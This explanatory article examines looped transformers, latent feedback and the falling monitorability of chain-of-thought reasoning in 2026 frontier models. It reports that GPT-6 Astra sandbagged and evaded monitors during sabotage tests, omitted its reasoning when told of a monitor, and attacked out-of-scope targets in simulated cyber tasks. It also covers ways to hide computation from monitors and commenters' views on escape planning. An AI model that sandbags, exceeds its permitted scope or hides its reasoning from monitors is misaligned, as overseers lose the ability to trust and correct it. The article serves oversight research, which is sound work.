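Huginn, the recurrent-depth model of 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters and a variable number of loops. Two initial blocks process the token, four shared blocks then run repeatedly, and two final blocks produce the output. On every loop, the shared blocks receive both the previous loop's result and the initial blocks' output, so the input stays available throughout. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training so that the model could run with different amounts of computation, and users can choose the number when they run it. With 32 loops, a token goes through 132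 block applications (2 + 4 × 32 + 2), and with 64 loops it goes through 260. The model can also stop when another loop barely changes its prediction of the next token. The benefit levelled off after about eight loops on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but mathematics and coding problems benefited from more.

Another experiment shows a similar difference between reasoning and knowledge. Repeating a layer gives a model more chances to use what it knows but no more room to store knowledge. The Decoder's *Math needs thinking time, everyday knowledge needs memory* describes a German team's test with a 12-layer model of about 200 million parameters. When each layer could repeat up to three times, the model scored 22% higher on mathematics but hardly improved on questions about social situations or physical intuition. It also scored 6.4% higher on mathematics than an ordinary 36-layer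 model that used the same amount of computation. The test was small, but it suggests that repeating layers mostly improves multi-step problem solving, which models also use written reasoning for.

### What two loops change for overseers

If the 100-layer model runs all its layers twice, it can take 200 sequential steps before each token instead of 100. That is still far fewer than the 100,000 steps an unlooped model can take while writing 1,000 tokens. The model would have to loop 1,000 times to take that many steps without writing anything.

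Even so, the model needs less text for the same number of steps. The puzzle with 500 rules needs at least five passes through an ordinary 100-layer model, with four written tokens in between. With two loops, the puzzle needs three passes and two written tokens, assuming the repeated layers can apply whichever rule comes next. A 150-step problem, which needs at least one written token in the ordinary model, needs none with two loops.

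A looped model won't necessarily write half as much in practice. The Chinese company Z.ai built its GLM-5.4 by looping 28 layers of an existing 750-billion-parameter model twice, and it tends to reason and check itself for too long, according to *Z.ai представила ИИ-модель GLM-5.4*, a report on the Russian-language technology site kv.by. Looped steps also aren't necessarily as powerful as those of separate layers. Ouro, with only 2.6 billion parameters, takes almost twice as many steps per token as the 100-layer example, so the number of steps alone is a poor measure of how hard a problem a model can solve silently.

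Researchers also disagree about how much a limit on depth protects overseers. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a threshold proposed by Fabien Roger. A model counts as relying primarily on text if every path of more than 100,000 serial operations passes through readable words. Each layer takes several operations, and Roger puts one pass through GPT-3 at about 400, so a model of that depth could loop 250 times and still qualify. Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has asked experts in circuit complexity, the mathematical study of what networks of a given depth can compute, about arguments of this kind. So far they have told him that a depth limit has to be very low to rule much out. He calls a limit in the hundreds "a fake bound". A wide network can do many computations in parallel at each step, and a count of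 sequential steps doesn't include them.

### Does looping hide the chain of thought?

The public dispute began when The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops some of its layers. The looped reasoning models above still write a CoT one token at a time, as any other reasoning model does, because each set of loops ends with a token. This contradicts Kahn (2026), who writes in Fortune, in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future...*, that the only natural-language output of a looped transformer is its final answer. Reusing layers "does not by itself suppress visible chain of thought", as Raschka puts it, because it adds hidden computation before the next token just as ordinary layers do. According to the LessWrong post, a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once. Its author guesses that the looped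 model may be slightly easier to monitor, since repeating the same weights limits what it can compute.

Raschka accepts that a looped model may need fewer written tokens, but says a larger model does too. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than the larger GPT-5.6 Sol for similar performance, and he doubts that anyone finds Sol much less interpretable because of this. This is a good argument against treating looping as a special danger, but it doesn't show that shorter reasoning is harmless. In OpenAI's earlier comparison, smaller models that reasoned at length were easier to monitor than equally capable larger ones. If looping works like added size, it may also make models harder to monitor.

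The opposing argument is mostly about what developers will do next. Several of the experts Kahn interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying and extending the technique. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting nonprofit AI Futures Project, told OpenAI's chief scientist that "even if OpenAI doesn't go further", others might. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worries that a looped model could have a "dial", currently at a low setting, that a developer could easily turn up.

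A developer of an ordinary model can't add depth when running it, and training it with more layers takes more compute throughout pretraining. A developer of a looped model might train it with few loops and add more later, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The recurrent-depth model shows that this can work, since it benefited from running 64 loops although its training rarely used so many. But its developers had prepared it for this by varying the number of loops during training. Nanbeige4.2-3B was trained with exactly two passes, and there is little reason to assume a model like that would benefit from ten.

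So far, the number of loops has fallen as models have grown. The 3.5-billion-parameter recurrent-depth model used an average of 32 loops in training, and Ouro uses four. Loopie, a 20-billion-parameter model, and GLM-5.4 both use two. Whether developers return to more loops probably depends on what they gain from them.

### How much computing power looping saves

According to Kahn, studies have shown that looped transformers can match standard ones with 50 to 90% less computing power. *SMELT* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University, ByteDance and elsewhere, found a reduction of 6.8 to 18.0% in training computation. The figures differ largely because the comparisons hold different things fixed.

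Most earlier studies compared a looped model with an ordinary one that stored the same number of parameters. A 12-layer model run twice stores half the weights of a 24-layer model but uses roughly the same computation and needs the same KV cache. An improvement over an ordinary 12-layer model might therefore come from using twice the computation. Kahn doesn't name the studies behind his figures, but his range matches the saving in stored block weights from running blocks two to ten times. Two passes save 50%, four save 75% and ten save 90%, so someone may have mistaken a saving in memory for a saving in computation.

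*SMELT* instead matches computation per token, total parameters and KV cache size as closely as possible. MoE models make this possible because extra experts add parameters but little computation. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, so each token passes through 18 layers. To offset the extra computation, the researchers narrowed its vectors to 1,056 numbers. That also shrank the experts, so they increased the number per layer to 288 to keep the total parameters close. The looped model ended up with 2.9% more computation per token and 0.4% more parameters than the ordinary one.

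The researchers trained 16 such pairs, the largest with 54 billion parameters excluding embeddings, the part that turns tokens into vectors. They then fitted a curve for each design that relates computation to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The saving is

saving = 1 − (computation the looped model needs ÷ computation the ordinary model needs for the same loss)

The table gives the estimates for different levels of sparsity, roughly the share of the model that stays idle for each token, with 95% intervals in brackets.

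| Training computation of the looped model | 85% sparse | 95% sparse | 97% sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ operations | 10.0% (1 to 22) | 7.8% (3 to 15) | 6.8% (4 to 14) |
| 10²¹ operations | 18.0% (8 to 28) | 15.8% (10 to 25) | 14.7% (8 to 25) |

The saving appears to grow with scale, but the largest runs used only about 2 × 10²¹ operations. The curves predict a saving of around 20% at 10²² operations, but at the two higher levels of sparsity the interval runs from zero to about 50%. The researchers say that predictions for much larger budgets would need training runs at those scales. If a 15% saving held for a $100 million training run, it would be worth $15 million. Few developers would ignore that, though it is much less than the press figures suggest.

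Other comparisons at equal computation are less favourable to looped models. Schwethelm and colleagues, whose work *SMELT* discusses, tested models without experts and found that running a block r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. Two passes are worth about 1.4 blocks and four passes about 1.9, so a looped model does worse than one that uses the same computation for new layers. The looped model in that test had fewer parameters, which could explain the result. According to kv.by, Z.ai also says that looped models trained from scratch did worse than ordinary ones for the same computation. It therefore converted a finished model, which noticeably improved quality for about 10% more training cost in a test on a 30-billion-parameter model.

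*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) made the same comparison and found the opposite, that training from scratch was better than conversion. Nanbeige wanted the most capable model for a fixed number of parameters, which suits small devices, whereas Z.ai compared models at equal computation. These aims can favour different methods, since a developer short of memory gains more from looping than one short of computing power.

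For overseers, the most useful result in *SMELT* may be that two loops worked better than three or four. In a set of small models with equal computation, the loss was 1.945 without looping, 1.926 with two loops, 1.939 with three and 1.936 with four. Keeping computation equal means that each additional loop requires a narrower model, and beyond two loops the narrowing hurt more than the extra looping helped. *SMELT* trained each model only once, but a separate team that matched training time instead of computation, with models of 6 and 20 billion parameters, also found two loops best. As long as this holds, developers who want a good model at the lowest cost have no reason to loop hundreds of times. However, these tests measured pretraining, and the LessWrong post argues that recurrence becomes more practical as developers spend a larger share of their computation on reinforcement learning.

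Looping also complicates the other incidental property, the division of a model into experts. In the sparsest SMELT models, a token's second pass through a layer reused only two or three of the eight experts from its first pass. An overseer who records active experts would therefore need a separate record for each pass, and might find that an expert serves a different function in each.

### Passing on a vector as well as a word

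An ordinary transformer uses the vector from its top layer to choose a token and then discards it, so only the token returns to the first layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, argues that this makes it hard for transformers to keep track of a changing situation. For example, someone tracking a ball hidden under one of three cups mentally updates its position after each swap. A transformer that does this without writing anything down has to store each update in a higher layer than the previous one, so its early layers lose access to the current position. It can write the position down instead, but that uses extra tokens.

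Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, return the top vector to the first layer together with the token. They combine the two with a gate:

input = (W_H h) × σ(W_G e)

Here h is the previous top vector and e is the vector for the token just written. W_H and W_G are tables of learned weights, and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. The model multiplies the two results number by number, so the token controls how much of each part of h is kept. This adds less than 1% to the computation per token.

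The researchers trained models with 1 billion parameters on up to 400 billion tokens. These models generally matched or approached ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. After instruction tuning (training on examples of good responses), one model trained on 400 billion tokens scored 71.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. An ordinary model scored 68.4% after the same number of tokens and 70.1% after a trillion. The ordinary model trained on a trillion tokens scored higher than the 400-billion-token model on a coding test.

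With latent feedback, models given no examples to follow also often solved mathematics problems with less written reasoning, as one would expect if the vector carried intermediate results that they would otherwise have written out. Raschka writes that this effect disappeared after instruction tuning, but Wang and colleagues say only that it became "less pronounced". They suspect that the models went back to writing out more steps because they were tuned on step-by-step solutions written by ordinary models.

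If that explanation is right, the text remained because of the training examples, not because the model needed it. The researchers suggest that training the model on its own attempts might keep the reasoning short. Reinforcement learning usually trains reasoning models this way, so a frontier developer that adopted latent feedback could see more shortening than occurred in this experiment. Nobody has yet tested whether this would happen, or whether the shorter reasoning is less informative to a monitor.

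Latent feedback adds no total sequential depth in the long run, as Wang and colleagues say, because 1,000 tokens still take 1,000 passes through the layers. But it raises the number of sequential steps that can bypass the text from 100 to 100,000. A model could write an innocuous sentence while a separate calculation continued in the vectors. Nothing in the experiment suggests that the models did this, but the design no longer rules it out. A successor, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026), passes on more information, including results from individual layers.

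### Replacing the written steps

Coconut, a method that researchers at Meta introduced in 2024, lets a model reason without writing tokens. At a marked point, the model stops choosing words and uses its last hidden state, a vector, directly as its next input. After a set number of these steps, it writes the answer in text. The researchers trained it on worked solutions in English, replacing the written steps with vectors a few at a time. A vector can keep several possible next steps open because the model doesn't have to commit to one by writing a token. In tests with a small model, Coconut did better than written reasoning on logic puzzles that required search, but worse on school mathematics.

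Text diffusion models produce a whole stretch of text at once and refine it over many rounds, so much of the computation happens before there is a finished sentence to read. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) report that their group at Google DeepMind has examined the transparency of one such model, DiffusionGemma. They hope the study will set a standard for assessing designs that reason in vectors.

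The largest published designs, GLM-5.4 and the SMELT models, loop their layers but still write text. So does the Full-bandwidth Transformer, which has only a billion parameters. Z.ai says GLM-5.4 performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters, but independent tests have not confirmed this. Even if they did, the result would support looping, not removing text.

### Technical reasons to keep text

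Astral Codex Ten argues that developers can't simply let a model loop until it has solved a problem, because models learn to reason from human writing. Models can imitate the many attempts, doubts and corrections that people have written down, but no comparable collection of reasoning in vectors exists. Looping also uses computation that could go toward generating more tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation has to balance the quality of each token against the number of tokens.

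Text also makes training fast. During pretraining, the whole passage is available, so a transformer can process thousands of positions in parallel. With latent feedback, the input at position 500 includes the vector from position 499, which depends on the one from 498, and so on back to the start. Computing these vectors in order would remove the main advantage transformers have over older recurrent networks.

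Wang and colleagues avoid most of this delay by running the text through the model several times. The first pass is ordinary, and in the second, each position receives the vector that the previous position produced in the first, so all positions can still run in parallel. Three passes were enough for the vectors to settle. Most of the training used a single pass, so training one model on 400 billion tokens took as much compute as ordinary training on 512 billion.

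Stability was harder to achieve. Models trained with only one and two passes worked at those depths but became unstable when the feedback continued for more passes. Using three passes in 3% of the training batches fixed the problem, though the researchers don't fully understand why. Looped models have similar difficulties. Nanbeige's developers found that using more than two passes made training slower and less stable for small gains.

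Latent feedback also complicates reinforcement learning, where developers often need to recalculate how likely the current model is to produce an answer that an earlier version wrote. An ordinary transformer can do this for all tokens in parallel, because the text contains everything it needs. A model with latent feedback also needs its own earlier vectors, and can compute them exactly only by processing the answer one token at a time. Wang and colleagues propose two shortcuts but have not tried either in reinforcement learning.

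The same dependence on vectors makes debugging harder. An engineer who has the weights and a saved transcript can reconstruct what an ordinary transformer computed at any point. With latent feedback, the transcript alone is not enough. In a test on four answers, three or four parallel passes recovered the stored keys and values to within about 1%, but even an exact reconstruction would consist of vectors, which developers can't read directly to find where a calculation went wrong. Nor can anyone yet search vectors for motives the way the investigators of the Hugging Face attack could search the agents' words.

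Shah and Farquhar expect that if readable reasoning is lost, their group will next rely on AI control, which aims to limit the harm a model can do even if it is working against its overseers. They want to keep the chain of thought readable for as long as possible, partly because it lets researchers investigate suspicious behaviour and build better monitors. They are also preparing their interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, for models whose reasoning people can't read.

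## What happened to readable reasoning in the frontier models of 2026?

At the start of 2026, the case for monitoring written reasoning depended partly on models being bad at disguising it. In March, OpenAI found that every model it tested was bad at this. By December, OpenAI and UK AISI had published evidence that newer models could do more without written reasoning and had more control over the reasoning they did write.

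### March: models could rarely change their reasoning

CoT controllability is how often a model can change its CoT when told to. In OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, Korbak and three co-authors measured it with CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks. Each task pairs a problem from an existing benchmark with one instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to solve a science problem while reasoning only in lowercase, or without using a keyword the problem calls for. The score is the share of CoTs that follow the instruction.

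A high score is a warning sign because a model that can avoid a keyword on request might also be able to avoid words that would alert a monitor. The 13 models in the test scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. They often noted in their CoT that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores.

Larger models scored somewhat higher on controllability, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both lowered the score. One 7-billion-parameter model lost more than 90% of its controllability while being trained on mathematics. If frontier models behaved the same way, the training that made them better at reasoning would also have made their reasoning harder to disguise. *Monitoring Monitorability* had also reported a reassuring result, that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time did not materially reduce monitorability itself.

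Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores slightly. The researchers also searched automatically for prompts that made models more obedient. These prompts worked on the kinds of instruction used in the search, but much less well on new kinds.

Obeying an instruction about lowercase letters is different from hiding a harmful plan, and Korbak and his co-authors present the test only as a practical substitute. They did not know why the scores were low or whether the scores would stay low, so OpenAI promised to report controllability in its system cards, the documents it publishes about testing new models.

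### September: the GPT-6 Astra system card

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) lists a decrease in monitorability among the most important things to know about the launch. Astra had more control over its chain of thought (CoT) than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to write incriminating information there. *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (Financial Express) reports controllability scores of 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking, 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.9% for Astra on CoTs of 750 to 1,250 tokens.

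Comparing CoTs of similar length matters because a longer CoT gives a model more chances to disobey the instruction. Suppose a CoT of 1,000 tokens has 50 sentences, and the model has to obey the instruction in every one. If it obeys in each sentence with independent probability p, it obeys throughout with probability p⁵⁰. The table shows the failure rate per sentence that each score would imply, and the result of applying that rate to a CoT ten times as long.

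| Model | Score at 750–1,250 tokens | Implied rate of slips | Implied score at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 1 sentence in 13 | Almost 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 1 sentence in 28 | Almost 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 1 sentence in 100 | 0.7% |

Real errors are not independent, and some instructions don't apply to every sentence. But the calculation shows how a steady fall in small errors can produce a sudden rise in the score, and why a model that controls a short CoT may still fail on a long one. This effect of length is also a reason not to compare Astra's 60.9% with the 15.4% maximum from March, since OpenAI did not describe the March scores as limited to one length.

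Monitorability also fell. The system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths" than for Sol. Shorter output cannot fully explain the drop, since it appears at most lengths.

However, OpenAI found that telling Astra about a CoT monitor could make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning, only commands to software tools, even at the highest reasoning settings. Leaving reasoning out takes less skill than disguising it. A monitor can detect that a CoT is missing, but it can then evaluate only the actions.

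### How far OpenAI's qualifications reassure

OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from adversarial tests, in which researchers told Astra to evade the monitor. In those tests, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. The tests don't show how often Astra would hide its reasoning if nobody asked it to.

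OpenAI also found no evidence of steganography, which here would mean hiding one line of reasoning inside ordinary text about something else. It concludes that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This follows from the argument about necessity, since a model with no hidden code must still write out its plans for hard tasks. But the more a model can work out internally, the harder the tasks it can hide.

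The third qualification is that Astra seems better behaved overall. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. Astra may have misbehaved half as often or, if the flags depended on reading the CoT, the monitor may have missed more. A monitor whose detection rate fell from 80% to 40% would raise half as many correct flags even if behaviour had not changed. Nothing published about the simulation suggests a fall that large, but the number of flags alone is not enough to rule it out.

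OpenAI added similar cautions to the card six days after the launch. It warned that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should consider the results alongside the limits of monitoring. It also clarified that its measure of "metagaming", reasoning about how graders or monitors will judge the model, counts only what the model writes down. A model that wrote less about its graders would score better on that measure even if it considered them just as much.

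In another test, UK AISI gave Astra simulated cybersecurity tasks and recorded whether it attacked targets outside the permitted scope. Financial Express reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol, so Astra was not better behaved than Sol in every setting. But its reasoning often showed that it had recognised the scope before going beyond it, so its CoT could still reveal a good deal when nobody had told it to hide anything.

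The decline continued with Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI found that it was better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review by the blogger thezvi. Monitors given both the CoT and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

### The dispute over Astra's architecture

Days before the launch, The Information reported that Astra loops some of its layers. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called the report "confused". According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana* (2026), he did not explain what was wrong with it or deny that the model had more depth.

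Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat* reports that OpenAI accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but says it did not intend this. Gizmodo reports that Korbak, then an OpenAI researcher, attributed the fall in monitorability to the models' greater intelligence and not to "architecture changes".

Both sides agree that chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring is becoming less reliable. In an essay published three days after the launch, Pachocki wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". The LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes this line with alarm. Pachocki had also co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to measure and report monitorability, as The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) points out. The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI made a design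 choice that sped up the decline, and whether other companies will take that choice further, as Kokotajlo worries.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Axios that the loss of visibility into models' reasoning was a bigger problem than the Hugging Face attack.

None of these statements from OpenAI confirms that Astra loops its layers. Understanding AI treats the change in architecture as established. OpenAI later listed architecture among the influences on unwritten reasoning, but its summary didn't specify which changes it meant or whether Astra has them. The claim that Astra uses a looped design still rests on a press report, which OpenAI has disputed but not fully denied.

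### What Astra can do without writing

Outside researchers cannot inspect Astra's layers, but they can test how much it can do without a CoT. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a September 2026 post, tested it on 37 benchmarks from *Think Fast*, an earlier study by the same researchers. They told Astra to begin its reply with the final answer, and it wrote no reasoning. The table compares Astra's and GPT-5.5's accuracy on some of the tasks.

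| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Following a chain of look-ups | 63% | 100% |
| Causal reasoning | 44% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles | 28% | 92% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |

Astra improved most on tasks where each step depends on the one before. In the look-up task, it made no errors even with ten steps in a row. More sequential depth could explain this, but so could better training that taught the model to use the same depth more efficiently. Sudoku also takes many dependent steps, but Astra was only slightly better at it.

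The researchers then estimated Astra's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model completes half the time. The benchmarks contain few long tasks, and Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, so a curve fitted to its results gave an implausible 2.5 hours. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks on which its performance didn't vary gave 9 minutes. They think the true figure is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

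The estimate depends heavily on results that nobody observed, and other analysis choices give Astra a shorter horizon. The median across the 16 benchmarks that gave usable estimates of their own was only 2 to 3 minutes, though this leaves out the tasks Astra found easiest. Requiring an 80% success rate instead of 50% cuts the horizon from 19 minutes to about a minute and a half. Even so, *Think Fast* predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028, and the low end of the range for Astra is already 8 minutes.

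They also tried adding meaningless filler text. When they put the numbers from 1 to 500 at the end of the prompt, Astra's accuracy in competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points. A monitor would see only a list of numbers. The filler helped little on most other tasks, and Astra did worse with it on one test of strategic reasoning.

Commenters on the post disagreed about how dangerous a horizon of this length is. One argued that a few minutes of planning is enough to decide to look for an escape route, and that a model can plan again any number of times during a long task. Another replied that 15 to 60 minutes is too little time to evade good monitors or plan an escape, but found the trend extremely concerning.

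The answer depends partly on whether a model can build one silent plan on another. Without latent feedback, it can do this only through something it writes. That could be a CoT, but it could also be a command or a file, so a monitor that reads only the CoT might miss the link between the two plans.

### OpenAI's November study

On 10 November, OpenAI published its own account of why monitorability was falling. According to Inc. Russia, Pachocki and colleagues tracked two indirect measures, controllability and the ability to reason without writing it out (no-CoT capability), in OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Better pretraining and some architectural changes raise no-CoT capability, while reinforcement learning and model-generated data can raise controllability.

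The measure of pretraining is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the tokens that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

If a model assigns four tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Pachocki and colleagues found that models with lower perplexity after pretraining are better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

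A likely reason is that people leave out much of their working when they write. If a textbook goes straight from "17 × 23 =" to "391", a model can predict the answer reliably only if it multiplies the numbers internally. Pretraining rewards the model for filling in such gaps. The link matters to overseers because pretraining aims to lower perplexity. A developer can choose not to score the CoT or loop a model's layers, but it can't make its models more capable without improving their predictions.

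In November, OpenAI said that reinforcement learning can raise controllability, which seems to contradict the March finding that it lowered controllability. The two studies probably describe different kinds of training. The March result came from one small model trained on mathematics, where obeying an instruction about style would have earned no reward. Frontier models train on many kinds of tasks, some of which reward following instructions exactly. A habit of obeying instructions in answers could then spill over into the reasoning.

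The small model may also have scored lower partly because it wrote more. Reinforcement learning often makes reasoning longer, and a model is less likely to obey an instruction throughout a long CoT. The November claim that reinforcement learning "can" increase controllability is consistent with some training reducing it. The March finding was too narrow to predict what would happen in frontier models.

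Model-generated data could have a similar effect if the older models that write it already follow instructions in their reasoning.

Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their CoT were no better at evading monitors. This makes sense, because to avoid suspicion, a model must know what would look suspicious as well as be able to leave it out. Astra would therefore not necessarily evade a monitor four times as often as Sol, even though its controllability score was almost four times as high.

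### UK AISI's December report

In May, UK AISI forecast that the foundations of oversight would probably erode without intervention. It then tracked several of them while testing frontier models before their release. On 2 December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. The findings are more credible because UK AISI does not sell models and had put its expectations on record beforehand.

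UK AISI measured unwritten reasoning with mathematics problems, rated by how long they would take a strong competition student. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes without writing any working, compared with about 6 minutes for the best model tested earlier.

UK AISI had earlier estimated 30 minutes for Astra, also based only on mathematics, and the independent researchers estimated 15 to 40 minutes. These estimates agree well given their uncertainty, but they all concern one model, and skill at mathematics may not carry over to planning sabotage. The size of the increase is better established than the number of minutes because UK AISI compared Astra with the earlier models on the same scale.

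UK AISI also told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, but they still had trouble keeping it up when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words. The calculation about slips would predict this difficulty. These tests used explicit instructions, and the report has no figures on how often models leave things out in ordinary use.

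If these results hold more widely, CoT monitoring will fail first on short tasks, where a model either needs no written reasoning or can control the little it writes. On long tasks, the model still has to write its reasoning and probably can't control all of it. But long tasks contain many short decisions, and a model may be able to make a harmful one without writing anything.

### Other developers' models

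Nearly all of these figures concern OpenAI, but the March study covered 13 models from several developers. Shivam lists them in *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests*. They include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from Anthropic, and open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, but nothing from Google. None of the 13 models scored above 15.4%.

Those Claude and open-weight models are older than Astra, so their low scores are weak evidence about their successors. The scores of 1.7%, 16.1% and 60.9% and UK AISI's figure of 40 minutes are all for OpenAI models, so they can't show whether models from Anthropic, Google and open-weight developers have changed in the same way. OpenAI's record may look worse than its rivals' partly because OpenAI publishes more of the relevant measurements.

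### Which causes can the evidence separate?

Controllability rose more than ninefold between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, before OpenAI released Astra, the model whose design is in dispute. A new architecture in Astra therefore cannot have caused that rise, which helps to separate changes in controllability from changes in unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data are more likely causes, and the November study links both to controllability. Its summary has no estimate of how much each contributes.

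Unwritten reasoning seems to have improved more abruptly. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about 3 minutes in the independent test, and no model before Astra exceeded about 6 minutes in UK AISI's tests. The timing is equally consistent with the reported change in architecture and with improved pretraining, because Astra could have had both.

Korbak's distinction between intelligence and architecture is hard to apply here. In the *SMELT* experiments, looping lowered models' perplexity for the same amount of computation. An architectural change can therefore make a model more intelligent, which can then reduce how much reasoning it has to write out. Korbak could be right that monitorability fell because Astra is more capable, and The Information could also be right about how OpenAI made it more capable.

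To separate the two, a developer could train one model with looped layers and one without until both had the same perplexity, then compare how much each can do without a chain of thought. Any difference would be due to the architecture. Academic researchers could run a small version of this test, but only OpenAI could do it for models like Astra. OpenAI has released data on its models' perplexity over time, and thezvi calls this an excellent sign in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Outsiders may be able to use the data to check whether Astra reasons better without a chain of thought than its perplexity would predict.

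The cause of the decline affects how much developers could do about it. If it was mostly looping, they could agree to limit the number of loops, but if it was mostly better pretraining, the decline would continue even if every developer kept an ordinary transformer.

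## Where does the comparison hold, and where does it fail?

Readable reasoning and the experts in mixture-of-experts (MoE) models both came out of the search for capability. If better pretraining is making models' reasoning harder to monitor, that search is unintentionally weakening a safety benefit it also produced unintentionally. No published work appears to compare the two as incidental safety properties, so the comparison is an argument and not a finding. The closest is an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, which names MoE models alongside ordinary transformers as designs that cannot reason at length without a chain of thought (CoT). But that passage is about latent reasoning, not about what experts might offer overseers.

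| | Written reasoning | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| What developers pay for | More computation steps in sequence | More stored parameters without more computation per token |
| What helps overseers | The steps are in words people can read | Some experts do a job people can name |
| What an overseer needs first | Access to the text and time to read it | Descriptions of the experts, and tests that remove them |
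| Use in oversight | Routine monitoring at OpenAI | None publicly known |
| Regular measures of decline | Monitorability and controllability scores | None |
| Can the model change it on request? | Yes, and newer OpenAI models do so more often | Unknown |

### What developers pay for

An MoE model is efficient because it runs few experts per token, whatever each expert does. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* cites a companion paper in which five differently structured routing schemes produced language models of statistically equivalent quality. The trained experts were not interchangeable, since intervening on particular ones changed what the model wrote. But if several ways of dividing the work perform equally well, the training score gives a developer no reason to prefer the one that is easiest to inspect.

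Specialisation and performance can still improve together. Both improved when Qiu and colleagues, who were aiming for better performance, balanced the use of experts over larger and more varied batches.

Written reasoning has a similar gap, because a model benefits from tokens that carry information whether or not people can read them. The evidence is weaker than it is for experts, because nobody seems to have published a frontier-scale comparison between a model that reasons in readable text and an equally trained one whose text people can't follow. Performance may also depend more on readable reasoning than on experts having meaningful specialties. Models learned to reason largely by imitating human writing, so a model that moved far from ordinary language might lose some of that skill. This would help explain why reasoning has stayed mostly readable through several years of reinforcement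 learning.

### Reading text and interpreting experts

Overseers can start reading a CoT as soon as they have it, but experts come without labels, and simple labels are often wrong. In *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026) argue that attempts to interpret experts have generally failed because they assumed that each expert covers one coherent subject. They propose instead that an expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow features. For example, one expert might deal with dates, closing brackets and the names of metals, so the label "metals" would miss most of its work.

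One method for describing experts starts with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal vectors into features that each tend to represent one concept. The method finds the features that best predict when the router will choose an expert, then turns them into a plain-language description. On gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, these descriptions identified the expert's tokens with about 65% higher accuracy than descriptions based on token statistics. An overseer therefore needs a second interpretability tool just to describe when an expert runs, and a separate removal test to find out what the model would lose without it.

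Reading a CoT still requires access to it. According to Exame, OpenAI temporarily asked UK AISI to process full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. The institute says this made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

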